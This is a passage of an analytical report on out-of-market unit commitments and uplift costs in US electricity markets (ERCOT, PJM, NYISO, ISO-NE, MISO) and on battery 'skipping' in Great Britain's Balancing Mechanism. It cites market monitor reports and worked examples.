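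The risk of such a loss gives owners a strong reason to be ready when power is scarce. But each owner acts on expected prices and knows little about what the others will do. If they all expect a windy evening, too few may start their units. Local needs are even harder to meet this way, because an owner may not know that a line limit has made a particular unit necessary.

### How plans become recommendations

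Owners declare their intentions in a current operating plan, which gives each unit's expected status for every hour and, for a battery, its expected charge at the start of each hour. The firms that schedule units for the owners keep updating these plans.

ERCOT runs its commitment software for the next day and then again every hour, and the hourly runs produce the vast majority of the orders. Each run takes a snapshot of the plans, adds forecasts of wind and solar output, and calculates a margin for each future hour:

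margin = capacity of online units − reserves they hold − forecast demand

A negative margin means the declared plans would not cover both demand and reserves. The software also checks whether any line would overload. It then looks for the cheapest remedy among units that their owners have listed as off and that still have time to start. ERCOT takes a unit's costs from the owner's day-ahead offer if there is a valid one, and otherwise uses costs it has verified or typical figures for that type of unit.

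The software will recommend starting a unit at almost any cost. Until December 2025, it assigned a cost of $100,000 or more to each megawatt-hour over a line's limit and $5 million to each megawatt-hour of missing supply, according to Skiles and Long (2026), in *Discussion on Recent Trends in Reliability Unit Commitment (RUC)*. Unit C in the three-unit market costs $216,000 to run at minimum load for a day, so at those values, preventing three megawatt-hours of overload would justify starting it.

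### Where the operator decides

A recommendation becomes an order only if an operator accepts it. On October 21, 2025, the 07:00 run calculated a shortfall of 7,943 MW for the hour from 18:00 to 19:00. The software recommended every unit it could, about 3,500 MW, of which operators accepted 87 MW.

The doubts about the shortfall were justified. Owners' plans had left out 3,985 MW of dispatchable capacity, such as gas plants, and 4,011 MW of batteries that turned out to be available that evening. Together these omissions slightly exceeded the calculated shortfall. Forecast errors were much smaller, with wind and solar output about 1,000 MW below forecast and the demand forecast off by about 1,300 MW.

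ERCOT's totals count only the start-ups that operators accept, so they omit the roughly 3,400 MW that operators turned down that morning. Refusing most of the recommended capacity was a far bigger intervention than ordering the 87 MW, if the on-screen recommendation is the baseline.

When operators do accept recommendations, they give priority to slow units. If the software recommends two units for 18:00, one that takes seven hours to start and one that takes an hour, an operator at 10:00 must decide on the slow unit within an hour but can wait until 17:00 to decide on the quick one. By then the quick unit's owner may have started it anyway, or it may no longer be needed. Skiles and Long found that most of the start-ups operators accepted in October 2025 were of units with longer start-up times.

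Market participants asked ERCOT to have its software treat quick-starting units as already online, since most owners would start them in tight conditions. Skiles and Long replied that this would hardly change the outcome, because operators already leave those units for later. ERCOT wants the software to rely on what owners have declared. Operators therefore apply an assumption about owners' behaviour that is not in the software.

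### What the owner earns or gives back

An owner who would lose money under an order receives a make-whole payment. If the unit makes a profit instead, ERCOT can take back some or all of it (claw-back). An owner can also opt out, treating the start-up as voluntary, and then keeps any profit and bears any loss.

In the three-unit market, unit C costs $9,000 an hour to run at its minimum load of 100 MW. Suppose the real-time price is equally likely to be $40 or $150 per MWh.

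| Owner's position, for one hour | Price of $40 | Price of $150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts C voluntarily, or opts out | −$5,000 | +$6,000 | +$500 |
| Follows an order with 50% claw-back | $0 | +$3,000 | +$1,500 |
| Follows an order with 100% claw-back | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before March 2024, ERCOT took back only 50% from units with a valid day-ahead offer. Starting C is profitable on average, but under that rule its owner would do better to wait for an order if the chance of getting one was more than one in three. Owners could easily qualify for the 50% rate because the offer did not have to be one the day-ahead software could accept. For example, an owner could offer a unit for hours in which it could not physically run.

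Consumer representatives proposed 100% claw-back in April 2023, with the monitor's support, and it took effect on March 1, 2024. C's owner now earns nothing by waiting for an order, so starting voluntarily is the better choice. However, the old rule can explain only part of ERCOT's earlier orders, because only about 40% of the orders in 2022 and 2023 went to units with day-ahead offers.

Opt-outs fell from 19% in 2023 to either 6% or 11% in 2024 (the monitor's report gives both figures). The example suggests they should have risen, since under the new rule opting out is worth $500 and following the order is worth nothing. Potomac Economics attributes the fall to the rule change. That makes sense if owners of profitable units now start them voluntarily, which leaves ERCOT to order mainly units that would lose money.

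Some units under orders still made good profits. Claw-back rose from $3.1 million in 2023 to $7.4 million in 2024, partly because the rate had doubled for some units. The monitor pointed to a large number of unit-hours in March and April. ERCOT's *Monthly Review of Reliability Unit Commitment Market Impacts* (2025) instead shows much less in March than in April, May and November, which had about $2 million each and together made up more than four fifths of the year's total.

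ERCOT first charges the cost of make-whole payments to firms with too little capacity to cover their real-time obligations, then spreads any remainder across the market in proportion to load. In March 2025 the payments came to $1,701,707, of which $6.27, a rounding difference, was left for the whole market.

This resembles FERC's abandoned proposal to charge uplift to those who cause it. But in Texas too, the charge is only loosely tied to who caused the cost. About 77% of the unit-hours that month were for congestion, which a firm short of capacity did not necessarily cause.

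### From hundreds of hours to thousands

From 2017 to 2020, ERCOT's reliability commitments totaled between 202 and 613 unit-hours a year, according to McDonald. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri caused long power cuts across Texas. That June, ERCOT adopted a more conservative approach, and operators began starting more units, and earlier in the day.

| Year | Unit-hours | For congestion | For capacity | Make-whole payments | Claw-back |
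|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 224 | 100% | 0% | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
| 2021 | 4,052 | 20% | 80% | $5.4 million | $3.1 million |
| 2022 | 8,245 | 13% | 87% | $42.8 million | $23.7 million |
| 2023 | 2,726 | 11% | 89% | $3.6 million | $3.1 million |
| 2024 | 1,976 | 37% | 63% | $2.7 million | $7.4 million |

Even at the 2022 peak, slightly less than one unit on average, out of more than a thousand, was running under these orders at any given moment. Make-whole payments per unit-hour were nearly four times as high in 2022 as in 2024, probably mostly because natural gas cost about three times as much.

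Orders dropped in the second half of 2023. The *2024 State of the Market Report* attributes this partly to higher energy and reserve prices, which followed ERCOT's introduction of a new reserve product and encouraged owners to start their own units. Orders rose slightly in 2024. New solar plants had lowered prices, so fewer gas plants started voluntarily, and operators may sometimes have ordered units on because solar forecasts had proved too high.

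In 2025 the total rose to about 5,300 unit-hours, and congestion replaced capacity as the main reason. ERCOT's count for 2023 is about 200 unit-hours lower than the monitor's, so its 2025 figure may not be exactly comparable with the table. Make-whole payments also rose, to about $3.8 million in the first three months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

According to ERCOT's review of March 2025, the units involved had on average a minimum load of 114 MW, ran at 119 MW and could have reached 348 MW. They barely ran above minimum, partly because ERCOT sets a floor of $250 per MWh on their offers. Units more than 50 years old provided 55% of the hours.

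### Why start-up times doubled

The units ERCOT orders on have taken almost seven hours to start on average since 2021, up from about three hours in 2017–2020. Longer start-up times make mistakes more likely because operators have to decide earlier. To have a unit ready at 18:00, an operator has to order it by 11:00 if it takes seven hours to start, but can wait until 15:00 if it takes three. Forecasts improve and owners update their plans during those four hours, so an operator who can wait will order fewer units that turn out to be unnecessary.

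McDonald presents the longer times and earlier orders as part of ERCOT's conservative operations. ERCOT says operators choose slow units because they can wait to order quick ones, which makes the choice look more restrained. Both accounts could be true, but ERCOT's explains the change since 2021 only if operators were less inclined to choose slow units before then.

ERCOT's operators sometimes wait before ordering a unit on. In March 2025, they issued about half of their commitments two hours or less before the latest time the unit could have begun its start-up.

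### December 2025, order by order

ERCOT's monthly operations report gives the date, location and reason for each of the 18 start-ups in December 2025.

| Date | Units | Region | Unit-hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1 | 4 | East, North Central | 63 | South Texas export limit |
| December 2 | 2 | North Central | 8 | South Texas export limit |
| December 3 | 2 | Coast | 17 | Possible failure of lines to Hutto |
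| December 4 | 1 | North Central | 5 | South Texas export limit |
| December 8 | 8 | Coast, East, North, North Central | 45 | South Texas export limit, system capacity |
| December 18 | 1 | Coast | 4 | North to Far West limit |

The export limit caps the power that can flow north out of South Texas. A unit that starts north of the constraint serves customers there, so less power has to flow from the south. An order to start such a unit can be necessary even when Texas as a whole has plenty of capacity.

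Unit-hours do not reflect the size of the units. ERCOT lists 23,391 MWh for December 1, or about 370 MW per unit-hour, and 128 MWh for December 2, or 16 MW per unit-hour.

The month also includes the change to ERCOT's real-time market on December 5, when the software began to schedule energy and reserves together. ERCOT (2026) had listed fewer manual actions and commitments by operators among the expected benefits. Operators ordered 93 of the month's 142 unit-hours in the first four days. After the change they ordered 49, 45 of them on a single day.

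A variation on the three-unit market shows why the new software needs fewer start-ups. Suppose demand is 750 MW and B has to hold 100 MW of its 300 MW in reserve. A and B can then supply only 700 MW, so an operator has to start C. If a charged battery can hold the reserve instead, the new software moves the reserve to the battery, B produces 250 MW and C stays off. The software can also help with congestion by moving reserves away from units whose energy would relieve a full line.

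Collins counts 129.9 unit-hours for December, excluding hours when units were starting up, shutting down or otherwise unavailable. That was 67% less than in November and about 45% less than in December 2024. ERCOT ordered no reliability start-ups in February 2026. A few winter months are not enough to separate the software's effect from the weather's, but the monitor and ERCOT agree that the change has reduced these orders, at least initially.

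### Batteries and the missing charge

Owners also began to submit better data on battery charge after December 5, which may account for part of the drop. The software can count a battery's capacity for a given hour only if the battery's plan shows enough charge for that hour. If the plan lists a full 100 MW battery as empty at 19:00, the calculated margin is 100 MW too low, and the software may recommend a gas plant to replace it.

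In all the 2025 cases that Skiles and Long examined, plans understated what batteries could provide by about 900 MW to 4,000 MW. Plans for other dispatchable units sometimes overstated capacity and sometimes understated it. On June 26, for example, those plans overstated available capacity by 879 MW for one evening hour, while the battery plans understated it by 2,124 MW. The calculated shortfall for that hour was 2,131 MW, and operators ordered 435 MW.

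ERCOT chose these cases because operators had started units, which they are more likely to do when battery plans make supply look short. The cases therefore do not prove that the plans are always too low. But an owner has little reason to be precise in the morning about a battery's charge that evening, because the best time to charge or discharge depends on prices during the day.

McDonald, the monitor's director for ERCOT, calls the accuracy of battery forecasts a legitimate and growing challenge for the process. This is one of the few points in the debate over ERCOT's caution where the monitor readily accepts that operators face a difficult problem.

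### Does ERCOT hold too much in reserve?

The monitor's main evidence of excessive caution is physical responsive capability, a measure of the reserves that could respond immediately if a unit or line failed. Its average rose from about 5,000 MW during 2016–2022 to over 11,000 MW in 2025, mostly because of new solar plants and batteries. It fell below 3,000 MW for 30 to 160 hours a year in the earlier period but has not done so since 2023.

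ERCOT's *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report* (Collins, 2026) rejected physical responsive capability as an accurate measure of how tight the system is. According to McDonald's summary, ERCOT reasons that wind and solar output can fall unexpectedly and batteries run down. A 100 MW battery with 100 MWh of charge can provide 100 MW immediately, but it can sustain only 25 MW over four hours. An average of 11,000 MW therefore gives little indication of how long the reserves would last on a difficult evening.

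McDonald answers that if these risks were substantial, shortages would have become more common, but they have become much rarer. This is a good argument about ordinary conditions, but it is weaker for the emergencies ERCOT fears most, because a few years without a shortage are little evidence about events as rare as the 2021 storm. ERCOT also objects that the measure includes units that ERCOT itself ordered online. McDonald adjusted for those units and for emergency reserves and still found a surplus in 2025.

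### A test of ERCOT's model

A modelling error by ERCOT provided better evidence in 2026. ERCOT uses a model to set its purchases of two reserve products, aiming to limit the chance of a Watch, an alert for low reserves, to one year in ten. The error led it to buy about 3,700 MW less than intended, on average. McDonald and Reimers (2026), in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, pointed out in late August that no Watch conditions had occurred. Reserves had not fallen below 4,000 MW in any interval, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 MW above the old record.

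This strongly suggests that ERCOT's model overstates the risk. ERCOT had not bought the missing 3,700 MW as reserves, but much of it was probably available anyway. The monitor wants ERCOT to count such capacity, called headroom, in full. The year's experience supports doing so in most conditions, though not necessarily in a storm that disables many power stations at once.

The monitor proposed different settings for 2027:

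| Setting | ERCOT's proposal | Monitor's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Event to limit to one year in ten | A Watch | Cutting off customers |
| Forecast errors to cover | Six hours ahead | One hour ahead, or three as an alternative |
| Credit for a battery | Output it can sustain for four hours | Output it can sustain for one hour |
| Headroom outside the reserve purchases | Discounted | Counted in full |
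| Extra reserves to replace the fastest ones after use | Required | Not required |

The first setting reflects different aims more than a disagreement about facts. In the model, a version of the monitor's proposal with three-hour forecast errors produces about 19 hours of Watch conditions a year, 2.4 hours of the lowest level of energy emergency and no cuts to customers. McDonald and Reimers regard some shortages as desirable because the resulting high prices pay for new power stations, but an operator responsible for reliability has less reason to welcome them.

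The choice of forecast horizon depends largely on which units operators rely on for backup. A one-hour horizon is reasonable if batteries and quick-starting plants can cover a forecast error. If the backup is a gas plant that takes almost seven hours to start, operators have to act on a much less accurate forecast than they would have an hour ahead.

The monitor's *Comments on ERCOT's 2026 AS Methodology* (2025) acknowledged that ERCOT's caution stemmed from concern after the 2021 storm and the prospect of rapid demand growth, but concluded that ERCOT's proposal went too far.

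### Do higher reserve targets lead to more orders?

Reserve targets are a direct input to the commitment process. If ERCOT raises the target by 1,000 MW and owners' plans stay the same, the calculated margin falls by 1,000 MW and the software may recommend more start-ups. McDonald and Reimers therefore expect higher targets to produce more orders. Some market participants expect the opposite, because buying more reserves gives owners a reason to start their own units.

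McDonald and Reimers say that history does not support this second view, since commitments have stayed roughly ten times as high as before the storm. That multiple fits 2022 and 2025 better than 2024, when the total was about three times the highest annual figure for 2017 to 2020. In its 2024 report, the monitor also attributed part of the fall in late 2023 to higher reserve prices. Higher targets can evidently both increase and reduce commitments, and the net effect depends on how strongly owners respond to prices.

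Collins agrees with the monitor that reliability commitments are undesirable and that ERCOT should avoid them where possible, but denies that they are a fundamental feature of conservative operations. The 2025 figures seem to support Collins's denial, because if most orders were for congestion, a general wish for more reserves cannot have been the main cause.

However, commitments for congestion and capacity are harder to separate than the totals suggest. On June 15, 2025, operators started 11 units over six hourly runs, and ERCOT listed the South Texas export limit as the reason, but all of those commitments covered hours in which the software had also calculated a capacity shortage. On May 24, eight of nine commitments for the same limit involved no such shortage, so congestion was clearly the reason. ERCOT's engineers said in January 2026 that they would look for ways to record whether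 each order addresses a capacity shortage, congestion or both.

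## Manual commitments and uplift in other US markets

Operators at PJM, MISO, New York, New England and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) also start power stations that the market did not schedule. The cost differs greatly between these markets, with total uplift in 2025 ranging from $0.11 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of load in MISO to $0.94 in PJM.

| Market | How units start outside the market | A leading reason | Uplift in 2025 | Per MWh of load | Local reliability part |
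|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Advance orders, often before the day-ahead market | Severe cold and slow start-ups | $765 million | $0.94 | Not separated |
| New York | Orders before, during and after the day-ahead market | A second failure in a local area | $82 million | $0.54 | $0.14 |
| New England | Local requirements in the day-ahead run, then start-ups in real time | Evening demand and line outages | $42 million | $0.36 | $0.01 |
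| MISO | Reliability orders, many of them local | Line outages in its southern region | $79 million | $0.11 | $0.04 |

The *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026) gives the figures for New York, New England and MISO. It is by Potomac Economics, the external market monitor for New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, which also monitors MISO and New York. The PJM figure is the total that Monitoring Analytics reported, divided by PJM's load. PJM's uplift almost tripled from $270 million in 2024. Energy prices rose by only 50%, so more expensive fuel is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

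SPP, whose market covers the central plains, runs a reliability process after its day-ahead market, and its operators can commit more units manually. The external monitor's uplift comparison omits SPP, but a chart of total wholesale costs includes it, where uplift is barely visible for any market. SPP's load averaged 33,388 MW in 2025, according to FERC's *State of the Markets 2025* (2026), so each $10 million of uplift would add about $0.03 per MWh.

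### What the totals include

Uplift covers more than manual commitments. PJM's total includes $43 million for lost opportunities, more than 60% of which went to combustion turbines and diesel units that PJM scheduled a day ahead and then did not call on. Only $0.7 million appears under voltage support. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to record the full cost of voltage support in that category, so the true cost is probably higher.

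New York, New England and MISO also compensate units for following instructions that move them away from their most profitable output. New England does so in more circumstances than the other two, which raises its total. MISO's monitor lists some of these payments separately. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025) shows $18.9 million in make-whole payments and $14.5 million to protect owners' day-ahead profits. Counting both would raise MISO's uplift for the quarter from about $0.10 to $0.17 per MWh.

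NYISO, New York's grid operator, reported uplift of −$2.47 per MWh in July 2025 and −$0.39 in August (*Market Performance Highlights*, 2025). Make-whole payments are never negative, so this measure must also include credits from elsewhere in the market's accounts.

Make-whole payments also exclude much of the cost of operators' input changes. From late December 2024 until February 1, 2025, NYISO's operators cut the limit on imports from PJM by up to 700 MW. They did this to protect an upstate line against the loss of a large generator, a risk the market software did not model. Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Chen (2025), in *Quarterly Report on the New York ISO Electricity Markets*, put the resulting shortfall in congestion revenue at $26 million. Make-whole payments across New York totaled $30 million that quarter.

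On the same scale, exceptional dispatch in California cost about $0.04 per MWh of load in 2025, and reliability make-whole payments in Texas cost less than $0.01 in 2024. Both figures are much lower partly because they exclude all other kinds of uplift.

### Preparing for two failures in New York City

Besides the usual protection against any single failure, NYISO must prepare for a second failure in parts of New York. New York City's version of the rule, which engineers call N-1-1-0, also requires operators to be able to bring every flow back within its normal limit after both failures.

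After two failures, an area may be able to import much less power than its customers use. Local power stations then have to supply the rest, and slow ones can help only if they are already running:

slow capacity needed online = local load − imports possible after two failures − local capacity that can start in time

Suppose an area could import 500 MW after two failures and has 350 MW of quick-starting units. Its one slow unit can produce 400 MW. The need for that unit depends heavily on the load:

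| | Forecast | Load slightly lower | Load much lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local load | 1,000 MW | 900 MW | 840 MW |
| Imports possible after two failures | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Quick-starting units | 350 MW | 350 MW | 350 MW |
| Slow capacity needed online | 150 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW |

An operator who trusts the forecast has to commit the slow unit. If the need lasts three hours but the unit has to run for at least 12, the operator commits 4,800 MWh of capacity to cover 450 MWh, or 9% of the amount committed. If load reaches only 840 MW, the area does not need the unit.

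On 28 days in the first quarter of 2025, NYISO committed units in New York City in case of a second failure. Patton and colleagues later checked whether the city had needed them, using the information available in the day-ahead and real-time markets about forecast load, the condition of lines and power stations, and possible failures. They counted the capacity as verified if that information pointed to a specific reliability requirement.

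| Result of the test | Share of committed capacity |
|---|---|
| Economic in the day-ahead market | 29% |
| Verified, and needed for the requirement | About 4% |
| Verified, but surplus to the requirement | About 22% |
| Not verified | 45% |

The 4% is partly a result of the units' size. An operator who needs 150 MW from a 400 MW steam unit cannot start only part of it, and the surplus also includes hours when a unit ran only to complete its minimum run time. Batteries and other small resources could match the need more closely, but the market does not pay them for meeting it.

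The unverified 45% is stronger evidence of waste, though some of this capacity may have been needed. The monitor gives two likely explanations. Some orders probably relied on load forecasts that were too high, and those units may well have been unnecessary. Others may have met requirements that the local utility had not communicated to NYISO. Those needs may have been real, but neither NYISO nor its monitor could check them.

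Generators committed for this rule received nearly $5 million in make-whole payments that quarter. The monitor recommends including the local requirements in the market model so that prices reflect them. *Highlights from the 2025 State of the Market Report* (LeeVanSchaick, 2026) still listed this recommendation among the highest priorities in May 2026. Operators made fewer out-of-market commitments in New York in 2025 than in 2024, which raised reserve prices. Buyers therefore save less than the full reduction in uplift.

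### The Greenwood line outages

A separate case in Brooklyn began with outages on two parallel lines between the Gowanus and Greenwood substations. One was out throughout the first quarter of 2025, and the other went out in mid-February. With both out, the greatest remaining threat to nearby equipment was a circuit breaker failure at Greenwood.

Several lines meet at Greenwood in a ring of circuit breakers. If one breaker failed, demand would shift to different equipment in a way that NYISO's market model did not represent. The software therefore did not start the local peaking units for this risk. Operators started them instead, in real time from mid-February and in the day-ahead market from early March, until one of the lines returned to service in late April.

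The make-whole payments came to nearly $8 million. NYISO charged the day-ahead part, about $1.7 million, to customers in the local area. It spread the remaining $6 million or so across the whole state because operators had given those orders in real time. The physical need was the same in both cases, so the timing of an order determined whether customers elsewhere in the state helped pay for a problem in Brooklyn.

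Operators elsewhere in New York also commit units for needs that the market does not fully represent. In the North Country, near the Canadian border, they committed units on 75 of the quarter's 90 days to prepare for a second failure. On Long Island, they committed units on 19 days because voltage was too high, which can happen when demand is low. The local utility used to switch lines off more often to lower the voltage. After it began doing this less, operators started large steam turbines more often, which lowered energy prices and added to uplift.

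### Why New England and MISO have less local uplift

In 2025, New England paid only about $170,000 for day-ahead commitments to protect against a second local failure. These commitments covered fewer than 100 hours, compared with more than 300 in 2024, and most came when planned line outages reduced flows from west to east. ISO-NE applies the local requirement within the day-ahead process, which means many of these commitments are not operator overrides.

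Customers have paid for this low uplift through transmission charges. New England has spent more than $13 billion on transmission for reliability since 2002, and its transmission charges reached $29.40 per MWh of load in 2025, compared with $14.00 in New York. The external monitor thinks much of this investment was probably uneconomic. Low uplift can result from building expensive lines, so it is a poor measure of how cheaply a grid operator maintains reliability.

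MISO paid about as much uplift as New York, but its load is more than four times as large. Its monitor credits better commitment practices for the low cost. MISO had also worked with the monitor on guidelines for managing congestion, trained its operators to use them and started tracking out-of-market actions. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Winter 2025* (2025) says these efforts contributed to a 95% drop in manual limits and dispatch orders for wind and solar plants that winter.

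MISO's real-time make-whole payments more than doubled in autumn 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2025). More than half went to a single slow-starting unit in MISO South, the region around Louisiana and Arkansas. MISO had committed the unit repeatedly because a study of transmission outages indicated a need. The monitor suggested checking the study's results against actual operations. This is a milder finding than the one in New York City, because the monitor raised the possibility that some of the commitments were unnecessary but did not conclude that they were.

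### How a raised forecast adds to uplift in New England

More of New England's uplift comes from quick-starting units that ISO-NE's commitment software itself recommends. Every 15 minutes, the software forecasts conditions for about the next 85 minutes and selects which of these units to start. A separate program then dispatches them. Operators can adjust the load forecast in both programs, and the external monitor found that these adjustments were the main reason the commitment software overestimated the need for quick-starting units.

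Suppose a unit costs $100 per MWh to run. The commitment software forecasts a price of $110 because an operator has raised the expected load, so starting the unit looks profitable. The dispatch software uses a lower load and sets the price at $70. The unit then loses $30 per MWh, and ISO-NE covers the loss.

This happens most often in the evening. Between 17:00 and 18:00, prices in the commitment software averaged as much as $50 per MWh higher than those in the dispatch software. In 2025, quick-start units received more than $10 million in make-whole payments after such start-ups, which was 65% of the real-time make-whole payments to units within New England.

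The monitor calls these commitments inefficient because actual prices did not cover their costs. But that test relies on hindsight, and a unit that loses money on an uneventful evening can still have been worth starting as insurance. This defence is weaker here because the pattern recurs at the same time of day, as it does with CAISO's evening adjustments. Owners who expect frequent make-whole payments also have a reason to bid above their costs.

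### Winter Storm Fern

PJM's largest recent commitments came in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern brought more than a week of severe cold. PJM declared conservative operations for January 24 to February 1, which let it order power stations to run before the day-ahead market had chosen them.

PJM (2026) later explained that it acted early because some units take a long time to start and others have cold-weather limits, so it wanted them available before freezing conditions arrived. The gas market was another reason to act early. Gas for a weekend usually trades on the Friday before, and January 24 was a Saturday, so an owner who waited for the day-ahead electricity results might have found little gas left to buy.

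On January 27, PJM expected demand to break its winter record of 143,700 MW on each of the next three days. PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026) lists forecasts of 144,400 MW, 145,300 MW and 148,000 MW. Demand stayed below 140,000 MW on all three days, so the forecast for January 30 was at least 8,000 MW too high.

PJM (2026) attributed the error to higher-than-forecast temperatures and extended closures of schools and government offices. The temperature error is easier to excuse, because closures are normal in a severe winter storm and PJM could reasonably have allowed for some of them.

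The cold was still exceptional. Average load over ten days was 5.6% higher than in any earlier ten-day period in PJM's history, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). January 29 and 30 also ranked among PJM's ten highest winter peaks. On the worst day, demand was 8,000 MW below the forecast, so some of the committed capacity was probably unnecessary. The amount depends on how many power stations would have failed or run short of fuel, which operators could not know when they gave the orders.

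PJM's uplift came to $805 million in ten days, more than its total for all of 2025. That was about $27 for each MWh customers used in those ten days. Cape Gazette's *Extra power, federal help kept generation stable* (2026) reported a similar preliminary figure from PJM, about $798 million for January 24 to February 1.

Gas prices explain much of the cost. On January 27, gas cost more than $100 per million British thermal units (MMBtu) at some northeastern trading points. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 MMBtu to produce one megawatt-hour, so the fuel alone would have cost $700. The real-time electricity price averaged $290 per megawatt-hour over the ten days. At those prices, a 500 MW plant running for 24 hours would have needed a make-whole payment of about $4.9 million.

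PJM spent $53.5 million on out-of-market measures during a storm in January 2024, about one fifteenth of the cost of Fern, according to RTO Insider's *PJM*. The two storms differed in gas prices and duration, so comparing their costs does little to show whether operators became more cautious.

The Retail Energy Supply Association (2026), which represents companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses, wrote to PJM's board on January 30, before the storm was over, with concerns about the uplift its members and their customers would have to pay. A supplier whose customers used an average of 100 MW over the ten days would have owed about $640,000 if PJM had divided the cost evenly. A supplier that had already agreed fixed prices with its customers could not easily pass this on.

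PJM replied on March 9 that the storm was historically long and that early commitment had ensured that units were available. This is a reasonable defence of committing units early, but it does not show that PJM needed all of them or chose the cheapest. Three days later, Monitoring Analytics called for transparent rules that let power stations compete for advance commitments in extreme weather. The monitor accepts that PJM sometimes has to commit units early.

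### Who should pay

The debate over FERC's abandoned proposal showed that the principle of charging uplift to whoever causes it is easier to support than to apply. If a supplier buys 900 MWh in the day-ahead market and its customers use 1,000 MWh, the grid operator has to find the other 100 MWh. Charging the supplier for that deviation seems fair if the operator has to start another unit.

ISO-NE applies this principle to financial traders too. If a trader makes a virtual purchase of 100 MWh in the day-ahead market, the whole 100 MWh counts as a deviation in real time because the trader has no customers, and the trader is charged a share of the uplift. But the purchase also led the day-ahead software to schedule more generation, which may have avoided starting an expensive unit the next day. The trader can therefore pay for uplift that the trade helped to reduce.

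| Market, 2025 | Uplift charge on virtual trades | Average gross profit on virtual supply | Virtual trades as a share of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $0.63 per MWh | $2.67 per MWh | 12.5% |
| MISO | $0.16 per MWh | $1.49 per MWh | 31.0% |
| New York | Less than $0.10 per MWh | $1.25 per MWh | 13.8% |

The charge took almost a quarter of the average profit on virtual supply in New England. The external monitor argues that it discourages trades that would bring day-ahead and real-time prices closer together. New York's charge is low, but its trading volume is only slightly higher, which suggests that other factors also matter. The case for changing the rule is still strong because most of this uplift goes to quick-starting units after forecast errors. The recommendation to change it dates from 2010, and ISO-NE has not adopted it.

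Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, has argued since 2011 that traders should pay uplift charges at both ends of an up-to-congestion transaction, and PJM has adopted this only in part. These transactions are financial trades on the price difference between two points, in which the trader notionally supplies power at one point and takes it out at the other. The monitor also wants everyone who uses the grid in real time, including exporters and companies that send power across PJM's area, to help pay for many day-ahead reliability commitments.

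Monitoring Analytics also disputes how much uplift PJM should pay. Ten companies received 70% of all uplift in 2025. Owners can offer units with long minimum running times and other restrictions, and PJM pays uplift based on those restrictions. The monitor argues that this rewards owners for keeping their units inflexible, and wants payments to reflect what a modern, flexible unit could do.

The monitor has also found units that received uplift without qualifying for it, for example because they had not followed PJM's dispatch instructions. Since 2018 it has asked PJM to correct $17.9 million of the most extreme overpayments, and PJM has corrected $3.9 million.

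## Cheaper bids passed over in Great Britain's control room

In the US markets, software calculates a dispatch and operators sometimes depart from it. In Great Britain, operators long chose the units and sent instructions one at a time, using software only for advice. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, often had no complete software solution to compare with operators' choices. It therefore measures how much energy its control room passes over in favour of more expensive options, a practice the industry calls skipping. In July 2026 the headline skip rate was 39%.

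### How the Balancing Mechanism works

Owners of British power stations and batteries decide for themselves when to run them, and trade at a national price that does not reflect network limits. Shortly before each half-hour, they give NESO a final plan for each unit. NESO then corrects total output through the Balancing Mechanism, where owners state their prices for changing those plans.

An offer is a price for producing more, and a bid is a price for producing less. Batteries can do both, because charging has the same effect on the grid as cutting output. Operators, whom NESO calls balancing engineers, should normally follow the merit order, which ranks these prices from best to worst.

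NESO prefers the lowest offers but the highest bids. A gas plant saves fuel when it reduces output, so it can afford to pay NESO for the reduction. If one plant bids £60 per MWh and another £50, NESO collects more by reducing the first plant's output. A wind farm saves no fuel, so its bid is often negative, meaning NESO has to pay it to reduce output.

### Why operators pass over a better price

The control room passes over some cheap units because they are in the wrong place. A Scottish battery cannot send power to England if the lines between them are full, and a distant power station cannot support the voltage in Cornwall. Other units are too slow, such as a gas plant that needs an hour's notice when the shortage is five minutes away.

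Batteries respond quickly but can run out of charge, so an operator facing a three-hour evening peak may prefer a gas plant to a cheaper battery that can last for one hour. The control room also had little information about how much charge each battery held. For years it limited battery instructions to 15 minutes, and NESO later extended the limit to 30.

Instructing many small units also takes time. An operator can get 600 MW from one large gas plant with a single instruction. Getting the same amount from 50 MW batteries takes 12 instructions, or 48 to keep them running for an hour under the 15-minute limit. The control room's tools, not the batteries, caused this obstacle, which owners complained about most.

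### The battery owners' complaint

In August 2023 the Electricity Storage Network, a trade body with 80 members, wrote an open letter to National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor. According to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023), the trade body put the average skip rate for large batteries at 80% between November 2022 and May 2023, and the cost to consumers at about £150 million. It blamed old computer systems and manual processes.

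In September 2024 the heads of four storage companies, Zenobē, Field, Harmony and Eelpower, wrote another. They claimed that the control room skipped their sites up to 90% of the time in favour of more expensive fossil fuel plants, as ESS News' *Battery companies claim UK utility National Grid skips their sites* reported.

The owners were clearly frustrated, but their losses are harder to establish. Gresham House Energy Storage Fund, which had 640 MW of batteries, said that delays to control-room software had added to market uncertainty and left its revenue below budget, according to New Power's *Battery operator Gresham House hit by delays in new Balancing Market software*. Harmony's investment trust also blamed the software, but New Power's *Investor says battery use in Balancing Market remains ‘sporadic’* lists other causes, mainly a collapse in reserve service prices as many new batteries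 competed to provide those services.

Sarasin & Partners (2024), an investment firm, wrote that shares in three listed battery companies had fallen by 47% that year. It acknowledged that the fall had several causes, but called tackling skips a key part of the solution. Share prices are a poor measure of revenue lost to skips, and the amount of energy skipped is only slightly better. A battery that an operator passes over keeps its charge and can sell it later, so the owner loses only the difference in revenue between the two sales.

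The owners do not appear to have taken the dispute to court. NESO invited industry leaders to a meeting on October 10, 2024. NESO's *Battery storage* lists four promised measures: a better dispatch algorithm, more control-room staff, new tools to show when skips occur, and an agreed definition. By December NESO had six new staff in place. It conceded at the time that these measures alone would not solve the problem.

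### How NESO measures a skip

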